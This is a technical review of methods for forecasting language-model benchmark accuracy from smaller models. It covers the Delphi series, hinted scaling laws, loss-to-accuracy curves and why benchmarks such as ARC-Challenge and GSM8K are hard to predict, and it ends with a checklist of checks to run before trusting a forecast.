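Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, released the Delphi models in 2026 to test how far such forecasts can extend. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) lists 88 training runs. Of these, 81 are small, using between about 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The other seven are targets, three at 10²¹ FLOPs, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens.

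Marin registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss in advance. According to *About Delphi* (2026), the forecast was within 0.2% at an extrapolation distance of about 300. In *Meta Models* (2026), which compares several methods on all seven targets, Marin's forecasts missed the loss by an average of 0.018 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), while the usual formula for parameters and tokens, fitted to the small runs, missed by 0.149. Loss can therefore stay predictable over a 300-fold gap, but the accuracy depends on the fitting method.

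GSM8K scores gave no comparable sign of later improvement. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the Delphi models on 256 of its problems, giving each model 64 attempts at each. All the models below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest scored 25.9%. A plain sigmoid fitted to the three smallest models predicted too high a score for the largest. When fitted to all the models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, it predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. One likely reason is that a plain sigmoid has no separate floor, so a few accidental right answers become the start of a very slow rise in the fitted curve.

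Apple's direct forecast of GSM8K had an error of 5.6 points, but it used only small models that could already solve some of the problems.

### Borrowing the curve from other developers' models

Marin forecast MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval accuracy in two stages. The first stage extrapolates a measure that improves even while accuracy is flat. This measure is the log-probability of the answer options for MMLU, and bits per byte for GSM8K and HumanEval, which require written answers. The second stage uses a sigmoid to convert that measure to accuracy. Marin fitted the sigmoid to outside models because the Delphi models score near chance on these tests below about 10²¹ FLOPs. The OLMo 2 models also scored near chance on lettered MMLU early in training.

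In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fit curves to the results of existing public models instead of training a new series. This gave them enough models to find that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly follow a smooth sigmoid.

Marin's model card gives the error of the loss forecast but not of the three benchmark forecasts. For GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues rebuilt the forecasting procedure with ten Delphi models, one for each of Marin's original compute budgets. Their bits-per-byte measurements differed from Marin's by 0.84% on average, so the reconstruction appears faithful.

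The first fit of both stages used only the smaller Delphi models. It forecast a score close to zero for the largest model, with an error of 16 to 24 points depending on how many models were included. Loss changed smoothly with compute, but this didn't help because the second stage, which predicts accuracy from loss, still had to fit a sigmoid to scores near zero.

They then added eleven outside models, which fixed the second stage. But the bits-per-byte forecast was too inaccurate over a long extrapolation, so the accuracy forecasts were poor again. The largest Delphi model is near the steepest part of the sigmoid, where a small error in the loss causes a large error in the predicted score.

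Van Adrichem and colleagues also object that a developer training a model beyond the scale of every public one has no stronger models to borrow from. The ByteDance team's use of Qwen2-72B has the same limitation. The objection limits who can copy the method, but it doesn't invalidate Marin's forecasts, since stronger public models already existed when Marin trained Delphi.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4 on HumanEval

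OpenAI had a different way of handling low scores in 2023. As the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, it forecast GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula is

−average over problems of ln(pass rate) = α/C^k

where C is compute, and α and k are fitted numbers.

Apple's direct law also relates the logarithm of a score to a power of compute, but Apple averages the scores before taking the logarithm. OpenAI takes the logarithm for each problem, which makes progress on hard problems much more visible. Suppose a model's pass rates on two problems are 50% and 0.5%, and a larger model raises the lower one to 5%. The ordinary average rises only from 25% to 27.5%. The average of the logarithms, converted back to a pass rate, rises from 5% to 16%.

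A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the forecaster has to run enough attempts for every small model to solve each problem at least once, or leave the problem out. A pass rate of 0.01% takes about 10,000 attempts per success on average, so the approach needs the most compute on the problems that small models solve least often.

OpenAI reports that its forecast succeeded on a subset of the problems, but notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale. The forecast extrapolates impressively far for one coding test, though it doesn't show that the full HumanEval score was predictable.

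*Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) later applied a similar formula to GSM8K, using Pythia models. It counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, and fitted a separate curve for each k. Forecasts from compute were slightly less accurate than forecasts from the probability of a reference solution when k was small, but more accurate when k was large.

### Giving small models part of the solution

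Van Adrichem and colleagues instead make the test easier by giving the models help. They measure how accuracy changes with the amount of help, H, and then forecast what a larger model will score without any. They call this a hinted scaling law.

| Method | Help | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The first part of a worked solution, placed in the prompt | Worked solutions |
| Masking | A worked solution with some words hidden at random | Worked solutions |
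| Logit mixing | A stronger model's influence on each next token | A stronger model that splits text into the same tokens |

For truncation and masking, H is the share of the solution shown to the model, from 0 to 1. The solutions leave out the final answer, so the model can't copy it.

Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. At each token, logit mixing adds H times a stronger model's logits to those of the model being tested. Suppose the tested model gives "7" a logit of 2 and "9" a logit of 3, while the stronger model gives them 5 and 1. With H = 0, "9" leads by 1. With H = 0.5, the totals are 4.5 and 3.5, so "7" leads by 1. For Delphi, the stronger model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the worked solution in its prompt.

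Showing a model more of the solution raises its accuracy smoothly, even if it almost never solves a problem alone. When van Adrichem and colleagues hid half the words of each solution, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7% on GSM8K. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones when shown the same share of the solution.

The joint formula is

Acc(C, H) = max(F, b + (a − b)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

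Here C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, σ is the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and b and a are the lower and upper ends of the curve. F is a floor that keeps accuracy flat until the curve rises above it. The method fits six numbers, F, a, b and the three β's, to the small models at every level of help. Setting H to zero then gives the forecast for the original test.

In the formula, help and compute are interchangeable at a fixed rate. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8, ten times the compute adds 2 to the sum inside the sigmoid, and so does showing the model another quarter of the solution. A model with 10²⁰ FLOPs that sees three quarters of the solution should therefore score the same as an unaided model with 10²³. Testing small models with help thus gives information about a part of the curve that they can't reach alone.

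The measured exchange rate was roughly constant except near the floor. With one joint formula per model family, the average error on the fitting data was 3.1 points for masking, 3.3 for truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing.

Help is useful only if it separates models that score equally badly without it. Software that gives the correct answer with probability H, and otherwise lets the model try, does not do this. At H = 0.5, two models that always fail alone would both score 50%, even if one was much closer to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that this kind of help adds no information to the ordinary scores.

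### How accurate the hinted forecasts were

The table shows forecasts for the largest Delphi model, which scored 25.9% on GSM8K.

| Forecast | Models in the fit | Absolute error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | Up to 10²⁰ FLOPs | 13 |
| Plain sigmoid | Up to 10²² FLOPs | 12 |
| Two-stage, Delphi models only | Several sets of small models | 16 to 24 |
| Logit mixing | Up to 10²⁰ FLOPs | Within 3 |
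| Logit mixing | Nine sets of small models | 3.3 on average, 6.6 at most |
| Logit mixing, one seed per budget | Nine sets of small models | 10.2 on average |

The forecast that came within 3 points had an extrapolation distance of 1,000, far longer than in Apple's study. The average error over nine sets of small models was 3.3 points, so the result wasn't due to a lucky choice of set. However, the sets overlap, so the nine forecasts aren't independent.

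Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra models so that each compute budget below 10²³ FLOPs had three seeds, and averaged their scores. Most of the advantage over the plain sigmoid disappeared when they used only the original seed at each budget (last row). Anyone copying the method should plan for repeated training runs as well as hints.

Masking and truncation, when used separately, also had large errors on Delphi at distances above ten. Their average did well only because masking forecast too low and truncation too high, so the errors cancelled. Truncation helped the weak models little, since those below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% even when shown the whole solution.

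The other tests used models trained further after pretraining to follow instructions or reason. The benchmarks were AIME, an American maths competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. For these tests, C was the logarithm of the parameter count instead of compute, and the forecast was the average of the masking and truncation forecasts.

In one case, AIME scores were available for only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. The plain sigmoid predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%, while the hinted forecast missed by 3.0 points. Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3, and the average of masking and truncation was more accurate than the plain sigmoid on the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons.

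The plain sigmoid is a weak baseline, since it missed by 88 points on that Qwen2.5 model and a forecast of zero would have missed by only 12. An error of 4.3 points is also large for a model that scores 12%. Hinting can show that a model will probably solve some of these problems, but it can't yet predict the score precisely.

Hints also help to compare models that all score close to zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME. Ranking them by one attempt per problem with truncation hints was about as accurate as ranking them by five attempts without hints. On Humanity's Last Exam, it took about six attempts without hints to match one with them.

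### Requirements and excluded cases

GSM8K comes with worked solutions, but the other two benchmarks needed new ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues had frontier models produce correct solutions and then rewrite them without the final answer. They kept 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, dropping questions with images, multiple-choice questions and any question for which they couldn't generate a correct solution. A developer who wants to forecast performance on problems that no existing model can solve would need people to write the solutions.

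Logit mixing is harder to use outside Delphi because few model families have a suitable stronger model with the same tokens. When van Adrichem and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model as the stronger model for its own family, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same level of mixing. The smaller models' logits differed less between tokens, so the stronger model's logits more easily determined the output. Rescaling the stronger model's logits reduced the error on the largest Qwen2.5 model from 6.4 points to 4.8, but they chose this correction after seeing the problem.

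The main results cover five pairs of models and benchmarks:

| Models | GSM8K | AIME | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Included | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | Not tested | Included | Excluded |
| Gemma-3 | Not tested | Included | Excluded |
| Qwen3 | Not tested | Excluded | Included |
| Qwen3.5 | Not tested | Not tested | Included |

Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded a pair if every model in the family stayed at the floor or if every model was already above it. It makes sense to leave out families already above the floor, because an ordinary curve can be fitted to their scores. Excluding families that never rise is more questionable, because a forecaster can't know in advance that the largest model will fail too. Those families would have been useful tests for false alarms, in which the hinted curve rises but the real score doesn't. The appendix plots the forecasts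 for the excluded pairs, but the 17 wins in 19 comparisons come only from the main five.

### Substitute measures for reasoning tests

Patel and colleagues chose from 80 measures that also depend on worked solutions, but the model is given these solutions and doesn't have to generate them. A model that would never produce a solution on its own may still predict many of its steps, given the preceding ones.

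Each measure combines one of ten statistics, such as the rank of the solution's next token among the model's guesses, with one of eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more importance to rare ones. The value for a solution is

measure = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

where mₜ is the statistic at token t and wₜ is its weight. The sum covers the last 1,000 tokens.

Patel and colleagues tested the measures on six reasoning benchmarks, two of which are described above. Of the others, HMMT is another maths competition, GPQA and SuperGPQA contain graduate-level questions, and USACO contains competitive programming problems. They trained a formula on four benchmarks at a time to rank 18 models from all 80 measures, then tested it on the other two. The table gives the rank correlation with the models' actual order.

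| Benchmark | Loss on general web text | Combination of 80 measures |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| HMMT | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| USACO | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The combination is clearly better at choosing between existing models, but it doesn't forecast their scores.

Patel and colleagues did extrapolate the measures on the reasoning benchmarks. From the first 350,000 training steps of OLMo 3 7B, they forecast the chosen measure at about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of the range it covered in training. For a version with further reasoning training, they extrapolated to nearly twice the compute, with an error of 3.8%. These results correspond to the first stage of a two-stage forecast, because they don't show how accuracy will change as the measure improves.

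Patel and colleagues forecast OLMo 3 7B's accuracy only on multiple-choice tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA. Their forecasts missed by an average of 2.4 points at about 18 times the compute. They acknowledge that they haven't shown the method can extrapolate accuracy on hard reasoning tests.

### When later training changes the score

A finished model's maths score depends on its later training as well as its pretraining compute. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* is a version of the largest Delphi model trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. During this training, its reward on hard competition problems rose from about 4% to 29%. The gain on new problems may be smaller, because the model was trained on the ones measured here.

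Zhang and colleagues estimate the score a developer can reach after further training, given the compute used for pretraining. They collected results for about 5,000 public models and tested roughly 2,400 more. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid curve of score against pretraining compute, placed so that about 98% of models should score below it. The curve therefore shows what the best existing training methods achieve rather than what a typical model scores.

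They sorted the leaderboard models by date, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. The estimates below, however, come from a fit that didn't split the models by date. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, MuSR tests reasoning about stories, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in MATH.

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Change between periods |
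|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% | Some early change |
| BBH | 70.0% | Mostly stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Mostly stable |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | Rising |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Mostly stable |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Mostly stable |

"Mostly stable" means the share of newer models below the old curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That check alone is lenient, because a curve set far too high would still pass, with 100% of the models below it. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that penalises curves for being too high, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks.

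Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so the check covers later models with similar compute. It shows that better training methods didn't quickly make the old estimates obsolete on four of the benchmarks, but not that the scores of larger models could have been forecast from those of small ones.

Maths was the main exception. On MATH Level 5, newer models beat the curve fitted to older models more often than expected, mainly at high compute. Pretrained models also scored well below what further training could achieve, whereas on MMLU-Pro they were already close to it. A forecast for the pretrained model therefore predicts the finished model's score better on MMLU-Pro than on MATH.

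A separate estimate by parameter count found that, between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These figures don't hold compute fixed, since developers have also trained models of the same size on more text. But 10²⁴ FLOPs is enough to train a model of this size on nearly 13 trillion tokens, and the table gives an attainable MATH score of only 54% for that compute. This gap suggests how quickly an estimate that pools older and newer models can become outdated in maths.

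## What separates predictable from unpredictable benchmarks

Researchers have offered several reasons why some benchmarks are harder to forecast than others. A benchmark may have too few questions, or its scores may fluctuate during training. Wrong answer options may interfere with the forecast. The target model may be too far in scale from the small models used to forecast it, or those small models may still score near chance. Published forecast errors allow a rough test of each reason. The OLMo 2 forecasts are the most useful for this because Bhagia and colleagues report both the errors and several properties of each benchmark.

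### Test size

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the sampling error of its score is about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The 7B OLMo 2 model scored 49.0% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, so the sampling error is √(0.49 × 0.51/14,042), or 0.4 points. It scored about the same on OpenBookQA, but that benchmark has only 500 questions, so the sampling error is 2.2 points. The table compares these sampling errors with the errors of the task-loss forecasts.

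| Benchmark | Questions | Sampling error in points | 7B absolute error | Absolute error ÷ sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 10.8 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.4 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
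| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

Test size may account for much of the error on OpenBookQA, but probably not all of it. The gap there is 2.3 sampling errors, which chance alone would produce about once in fifty tries. Chance can't explain the errors on the two ARC benchmarks.

The formula also tends to overstate the noise in a forecast. The small models and the target answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers all their scores and adds little error to the curve. On OpenBookQA, the accuracy of the largest of the small models varied between late checkpoints with a standard deviation of only 0.95 points.

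A long test doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. With task cross-entropy as the loss, the MMLU forecast missed by 9.0 points, more than 20 times the sampling error. More questions make it easier to tell a real error from sampling noise, but they don't correct a wrong formula. OpenBookQA would need about 10,000 questions to reduce its sampling error to half a point.

### Checkpoint noise

Bhagia and colleagues suggest a warning sign that a developer can measure before training the target model. They calculated the standard deviation of task loss and accuracy over the last ten checkpoints of the largest small model's longest training run. The table lists these standard deviations for ten benchmarks, with the prediction errors for the 7B target.

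| Benchmark | Noise in loss (bits per byte) | Noise in accuracy (points) | Relative error of the curve alone | Relative chained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 0.0115 | 0.48 | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| BoolQ | 0.0068 | 1.86 | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.0056 | 0.35 | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0047 | 0.95 | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.0045 | 0.43 | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0037 | 0.40 | 7.6% | 16.9% |
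| MMLU | 0.0026 | 0.10 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Social IQa | 0.0024 | 0.32 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| PIQA | 0.0019 | 0.24 | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0007 | 0.16 | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The reported correlation between the noise in the loss and the error of the curve from loss to accuracy is 0.82. Winogrande has by far the most noise and the largest error, and without it the correlation falls to 0.33.

A developer cares more about the chained error, but its correlation with the noise is only 0.32 across all ten benchmarks. With so few benchmarks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. ARC-Challenge, for example, has the largest chained error but less noise than five of the other benchmarks.

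Noise in the loss works better as a cut-off. The four benchmarks with the least noise all have chained errors of 2% or less. Of the other six, only BoolQ has an error that low, and the errors in its two stages went in opposite directions. The cut-off is easy to see once the results are known, so it needs testing on other models.

Noise is also a doubtful explanation for the ARC errors. The noise in ARC-Challenge loss is 0.0037, which changes the forecast by at most 0.4 points on the fitted curve, although extrapolation can magnify small errors in the fitted points. When Bhagia and colleagues used C4 loss, the accuracies were just as noisy, but the forecasts missed both ARC benchmarks by only about a point on the 7B model. HellaSwag and Social IQa have much less noise in task loss, yet their forecasts from C4 loss were off by 3.7 points.

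### Competition from wrong options

Another explanation concerns how testers calculate accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. It breaks the calculation into steps:

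1. The model assigns a log-probability to the right option. Task loss is based on this number.
2. Taking the exponential turns it into a probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right option's share.
4. The answer counts as correct if the right option has the largest share.

The probabilities of the wrong options first matter at the third step. If a model gives the right option of a four-option question a probability of 40%, it answers correctly when the remaining 60% is spread evenly over the three wrong options, but incorrectly when all of it falls on one of them.

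Two models can therefore have the same task loss but very different accuracy. In this invented example, both models give the right option the same probability on every question.

| Question | Right option, both models | Strongest wrong option, model X | Strongest wrong option, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 10% | 10% |

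Both models have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits on the correct options, an average of 2.5. If every answer is four bytes long, their task loss is 0.625 bits per byte. Model X gets three questions right and scores 75%, while model Y gets only the first right and scores 25%. A curve from task loss to accuracy would predict the same score for both.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect on real models by calculating the rank correlation between training compute and the result on each question within a model family. The table shows the share of ARC-Challenge questions with a correlation above 0.75.

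| Measure | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | About 90% |
| Probability of the right option | About 90% |
| Right option's share among the listed options | About 40% |
| Brier score | About 40% |
| Accuracy | Lower still |

The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and those of a perfect answer. Unlike accuracy, which jumps from 0 to 1, it changes gradually, but it doesn't recover what is lost in the third step. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the correlations weakened in the same order in 82.4% to 90.4% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic they checked. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier work that a well-chosen measure can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it.

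Part of the last drop occurs because each answer is scored only as right or wrong. Suppose eight models of increasing compute answer one question, and the answer changes from wrong to right once and never changes back. The correlation with compute is 0.87 if the change comes halfway, but 0.58 if only the largest model is right, which is below the cut-off even though progress is equally orderly. The drop at the third step is better evidence, because the right option's share can take any value between 0 and 1.

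A benchmark's total score can rise smoothly even when results on single questions are erratic. For the Apple models, Krajewski and colleagues fitted a curve from C4 loss to HellaSwag accuracy with an R² of 0.9997 and a typical error of 0.2 points. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability among the wrong options don't average out over a benchmark, because accuracy depends on whether one particular wrong option overtakes the right one. They are right that the average probability of the wrong options is not enough to calculate the score, but this doesn't prevent the score from rising smoothly.

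The probability that models assign to wrong options explains why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss, but not why HellaSwag is easier to forecast than ARC-Challenge. Schaeffer and colleagues found similar patterns on all their benchmarks, including HellaSwag and PIQA. In the OLMo 2 forecast for ARC-Challenge, 5.7 of the 10.4 points of error came from the predicted loss on the right answers, which doesn't depend on the wrong options.

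A forecaster could try to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, which gives some support for this approach. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers leave open whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

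### Distance and starting score

Accuracy should be harder to forecast when the extrapolation is longer or starts from small models whose accuracy is still near chance. The table lists the main forecasts in order of extrapolation distance. When a forecast covers several benchmarks, the error is an average.

| Forecast | Extrapolation distance | Scores of the small models | Absolute error in points |
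|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, direct law, twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7 | Above chance, because the fit left out the others | 2.0 |
| GSM8K on Delphi, plain sigmoid | 10 | **Near zero** | 12 |
| OLMo 2 13B, repeat by Heineman and colleagues | About 32 | Above chance | 2.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B, task loss | About 80 | Above chance | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B, task loss | About 200 | Above chance | 4.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B, task loss | About 590 | Above chance | Under 3 on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, larger on ARC |
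| GSM8K on Delphi, plain sigmoid | 1,000 | **Near zero** | 13 |
| GSM8K on Delphi, with hints | 1,000 | **Near zero without hints** | Under 3 |
| Llama 3 405B, ARC-Challenge | 3,800 | Not reported | "Slightly" too low |

Among forecasts that start above chance, the average error rises from 2.0 to 4.2 points as the forecast distance increases. The rise is modest, and the studies also differ in their formulas, benchmarks and training.

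The GSM8K forecasts are easier to compare because they share a target. Using small models a hundred times closer to that target reduced the plain sigmoid's error by only 1 point. Van Adrichem and colleagues kept the longer distance but added hints, which reduced the error by at least 10 points. Distance therefore mattered much less than whether the small models' results showed any sign of progress.

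Apple's researchers also tested longer extrapolations by lowering the compute limit for the models used in the fit. Their lowest limit was 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 630 times below the largest target. On most benchmarks, the direct law's average error stayed relatively low at every limit. These averages include targets much closer to the limit, so they don't show the error at the full 630-fold distance.

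Once the small models score above chance, how far above seems to matter little for forecast error. The largest OLMo 2 small model scored 15% of the way from chance to perfect on MMLU, which had the best forecast. It scored 20% of the way on ARC-Challenge and 60% on ARC-Easy, which had the two worst forecasts. Across the eight benchmarks, the correlation between this percentage and the forecast error for the 7B target is −0.08.

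A small rise above chance can be enough to forecast a benchmark if the test has many questions. On MMLU, the largest of the small models scored 11 points above chance, which is about 27 standard errors. On OpenBookQA, it scored 13 points above chance, but that is only 6 standard errors. The score has to be clearly above chance relative to the sampling noise, so the number of points needed depends on the test.

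### ARC-Challenge across the studies

None of these factors explains the ARC-Challenge results. Forecasts of this benchmark have missed by anything from 0.7 to more than 13 points.

| Target | Method | Extrapolation distance | Absolute error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's larger models | Direct law | Up to 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Apple's larger models | Flexible direct curve | Up to 6.7 | 1.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Measure chosen beforehand | About 18 | 2.2 |
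| OLMo 3 7B | Curve from training steps | About 18 | 7.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Curve from validation loss | About 18 | 13.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B, repeat | Task loss | About 32 | 8.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | C4 loss | About 80 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Task loss | About 80 | 10.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Task cross-entropy | About 80 | 13.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | One merged formula | About 80 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 405B | Task loss, with older models in the fit | 3,800 | "Slightly" too low |

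The four forecasts for OLMo 2 7B are the most informative because they differ only in the loss and the formulas used. They have the same questions, small models, target and actual score, yet their errors range from 0.9 to 13.4 points. Test size, noise in the accuracy scores and extrapolation distance can't explain this difference because they are identical in all four.

No type of loss reliably gives the best forecast either. Validation loss gave the best forecast for OLMo 2 7B and the worst for OLMo 3 7B, and task loss gave much better forecasts for Meta than for OLMo 2, though these tests also differed in other ways.

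Whether a benchmark's results follow a simple curve can also depend on which models are tested. Lourie and colleagues classed ARC-Challenge as nonmonotonic in the models they reanalysed, but Apple's direct law fitted it well enough to forecast larger models' scores to within a point. Answer format matters too, since lettered options narrow the gap between ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy. Calling ARC-Challenge predictable or unpredictable therefore makes little sense without naming the loss, format, formula and models.

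### Knowledge and reasoning

Tests of knowledge might be more predictable than tests of reasoning, because a model could gather facts steadily but need several skills at once to solve a maths problem. Two studies cover enough benchmarks of both kinds for a rough comparison.

| Forecasts | Knowledge: average error | Reasoning and code: average error |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, direct law | 1.5 | 2.9 |
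| Apple, direct law, without GSM8K | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| ByteDance, direct curve | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| ByteDance, grouping with Qwen2-72B | 1.7 | 1.3 |

In Apple's study, the knowledge tests are SciQ, WebQS, TriviaQA and the two ARC benchmarks, and the others are GSM8K, HumanEval and LBPP. In ByteDance's, the knowledge tests are TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, and the reasoning tests are GSM8K, MATH and BBH. The division is debatable because MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge also require reasoning.

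Apple's gap comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where scores were rising steeply, and ByteDance's gap reverses with a different method. The OLMo 2 results don't fit the idea either, because MMLU had the best forecast and ARC-Easy the second-worst, although both test knowledge.

Krajewski and colleagues tested how well a model's accuracy on one MMLU subject predicts its accuracy on the whole test. The results at first seem to support the distinction, but the test measured fit, not how well accuracy can be forecast for a larger model.

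| Subject | R² |
|---|---|
| Sociology | 0.99 |
| High-school psychology | 0.99 |
| Nutrition | 0.98 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.90 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.52 |
| Formal logic | 0.50 |
| College physics | 0.44 |
| Global facts | 0.24 |

Algebra, logic and physics follow the total less closely, but so does global facts, which is almost pure recall and has the lowest R² in the table. Elementary mathematics follows it closely. Abstract algebra, college physics and global facts are among the smallest subjects, with about 100 questions each, so their scores have a sampling error of 4 to 5 points. Test size probably explains at least some of the pattern.

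Reasoning tests are often harder to forecast because many require a written answer that depends on several correct steps. Small models therefore score near zero, as the small Delphi models did on GSM8K.

### Ratings for the recurring benchmarks

The next table separates two meanings of "predictable". The second column describes how closely existing results follow a curve, and the error columns show how far off forecasts for larger models were. The errors for each of the first eight benchmarks come from seven or eight forecasts, many of which use the same small models. Six are OLMo 2 forecasts, one for each combination of the three losses and two targets. The others are the repeat by Heineman and colleagues and, where it covers the benchmark, Apple's direct law.

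| Benchmark | Fit to existing results | Range of absolute errors | Median | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Close | 0.6 to 2.5 | 1.1 | Good, though scores rise little |
| Social IQa | Unclear, because one test had wrong labels | 0.5 to 4.7 | 1.2 | Fair, with some help from cancelling errors |
| MMLU | Close, but the curve differs between studies | 0.3 to 10.4 | 1.7 | Good with task loss and ranked classification |
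| CommonsenseQA | Close in one study, nonmonotonic in another | 0.6 to 5.2 | 3.1 | Fair |
| HellaSwag | Close | 0.3 to 8.7 | 3.4 | Good if the loss forecast is very accurate |
| OpenBookQA | Close | 0.1 to 5.2 | 3.7 | Weak, because the test is too short |
| ARC-Easy | Close | 1.0 to 10.0 | 4.8 | Depends on the method |
| ARC-Challenge | Close in one study, nonmonotonic in another | 0.7 to 13.1 | 9.4 | Depends on the method |
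| Winogrande | Close in one study, noisy in another | 1.2 and 10.0 | | Unsettled |
| BoolQ | Noisy | 4.1 | | Poor, because scores fluctuate |
| HumanEval | Close | 1.7 | | Promising, but with little evidence |
| GSM8K | Flat near zero, then rising | 5.6 | | Fair once small models solve some problems, poor before |

The last four rows use only the repeat and Apple's direct law, so they leave out the Delphi forecasts for GSM8K. The highest errors on MMLU and HellaSwag come from task cross-entropy, so a developer who avoided it would get smaller errors than the range suggests.

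### Checks before trusting a forecast

Some checks need only the small models:

1. Plot the small models' scores on the exact test that will score the target. Lourie and colleagues recommend such plots, along with standard tests of the fit, for every new setting.
2. Compare the small models' lead over chance with the sampling error. If it is only one or two sampling errors, use a longer test or hints.
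3. Measure the noise between late checkpoints of the largest small model. It also helps to repeat the training with other seeds, as it did for the hinted forecasts on Delphi.
4. Leave out the largest small models and forecast them from the rest, with several compute limits. Compare the error with the rise in the score.
5. Refit the curve many times on random selections of the small models. Krajewski and colleagues suggest this as a way to give a range instead of a single number.
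6. Forecast the target with at least two losses or formulas and compare the results.

The last check would have given a useful warning for OLMo 2. The task-loss forecasts are published, but the published errors for the C4-loss forecasts don't show whether each forecast was too high or too low. The gap between the task-loss and C4-loss forecasts for the 7B model therefore has two possible values.

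| Benchmark | Gap between the task-loss and C4-loss forecasts | Absolute error with task loss |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 9.5 or 11.3 | 10.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.0 or 9.0 | 8.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 4.2 or 6.2 | 5.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.1 or 7.3 | 3.1 |
| HellaSwag | 2.5 or 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 2.5 or 4.9 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 0.5 or 1.7 | 0.6 |
| PIQA | 0.2 or 1.4 | 0.8 |

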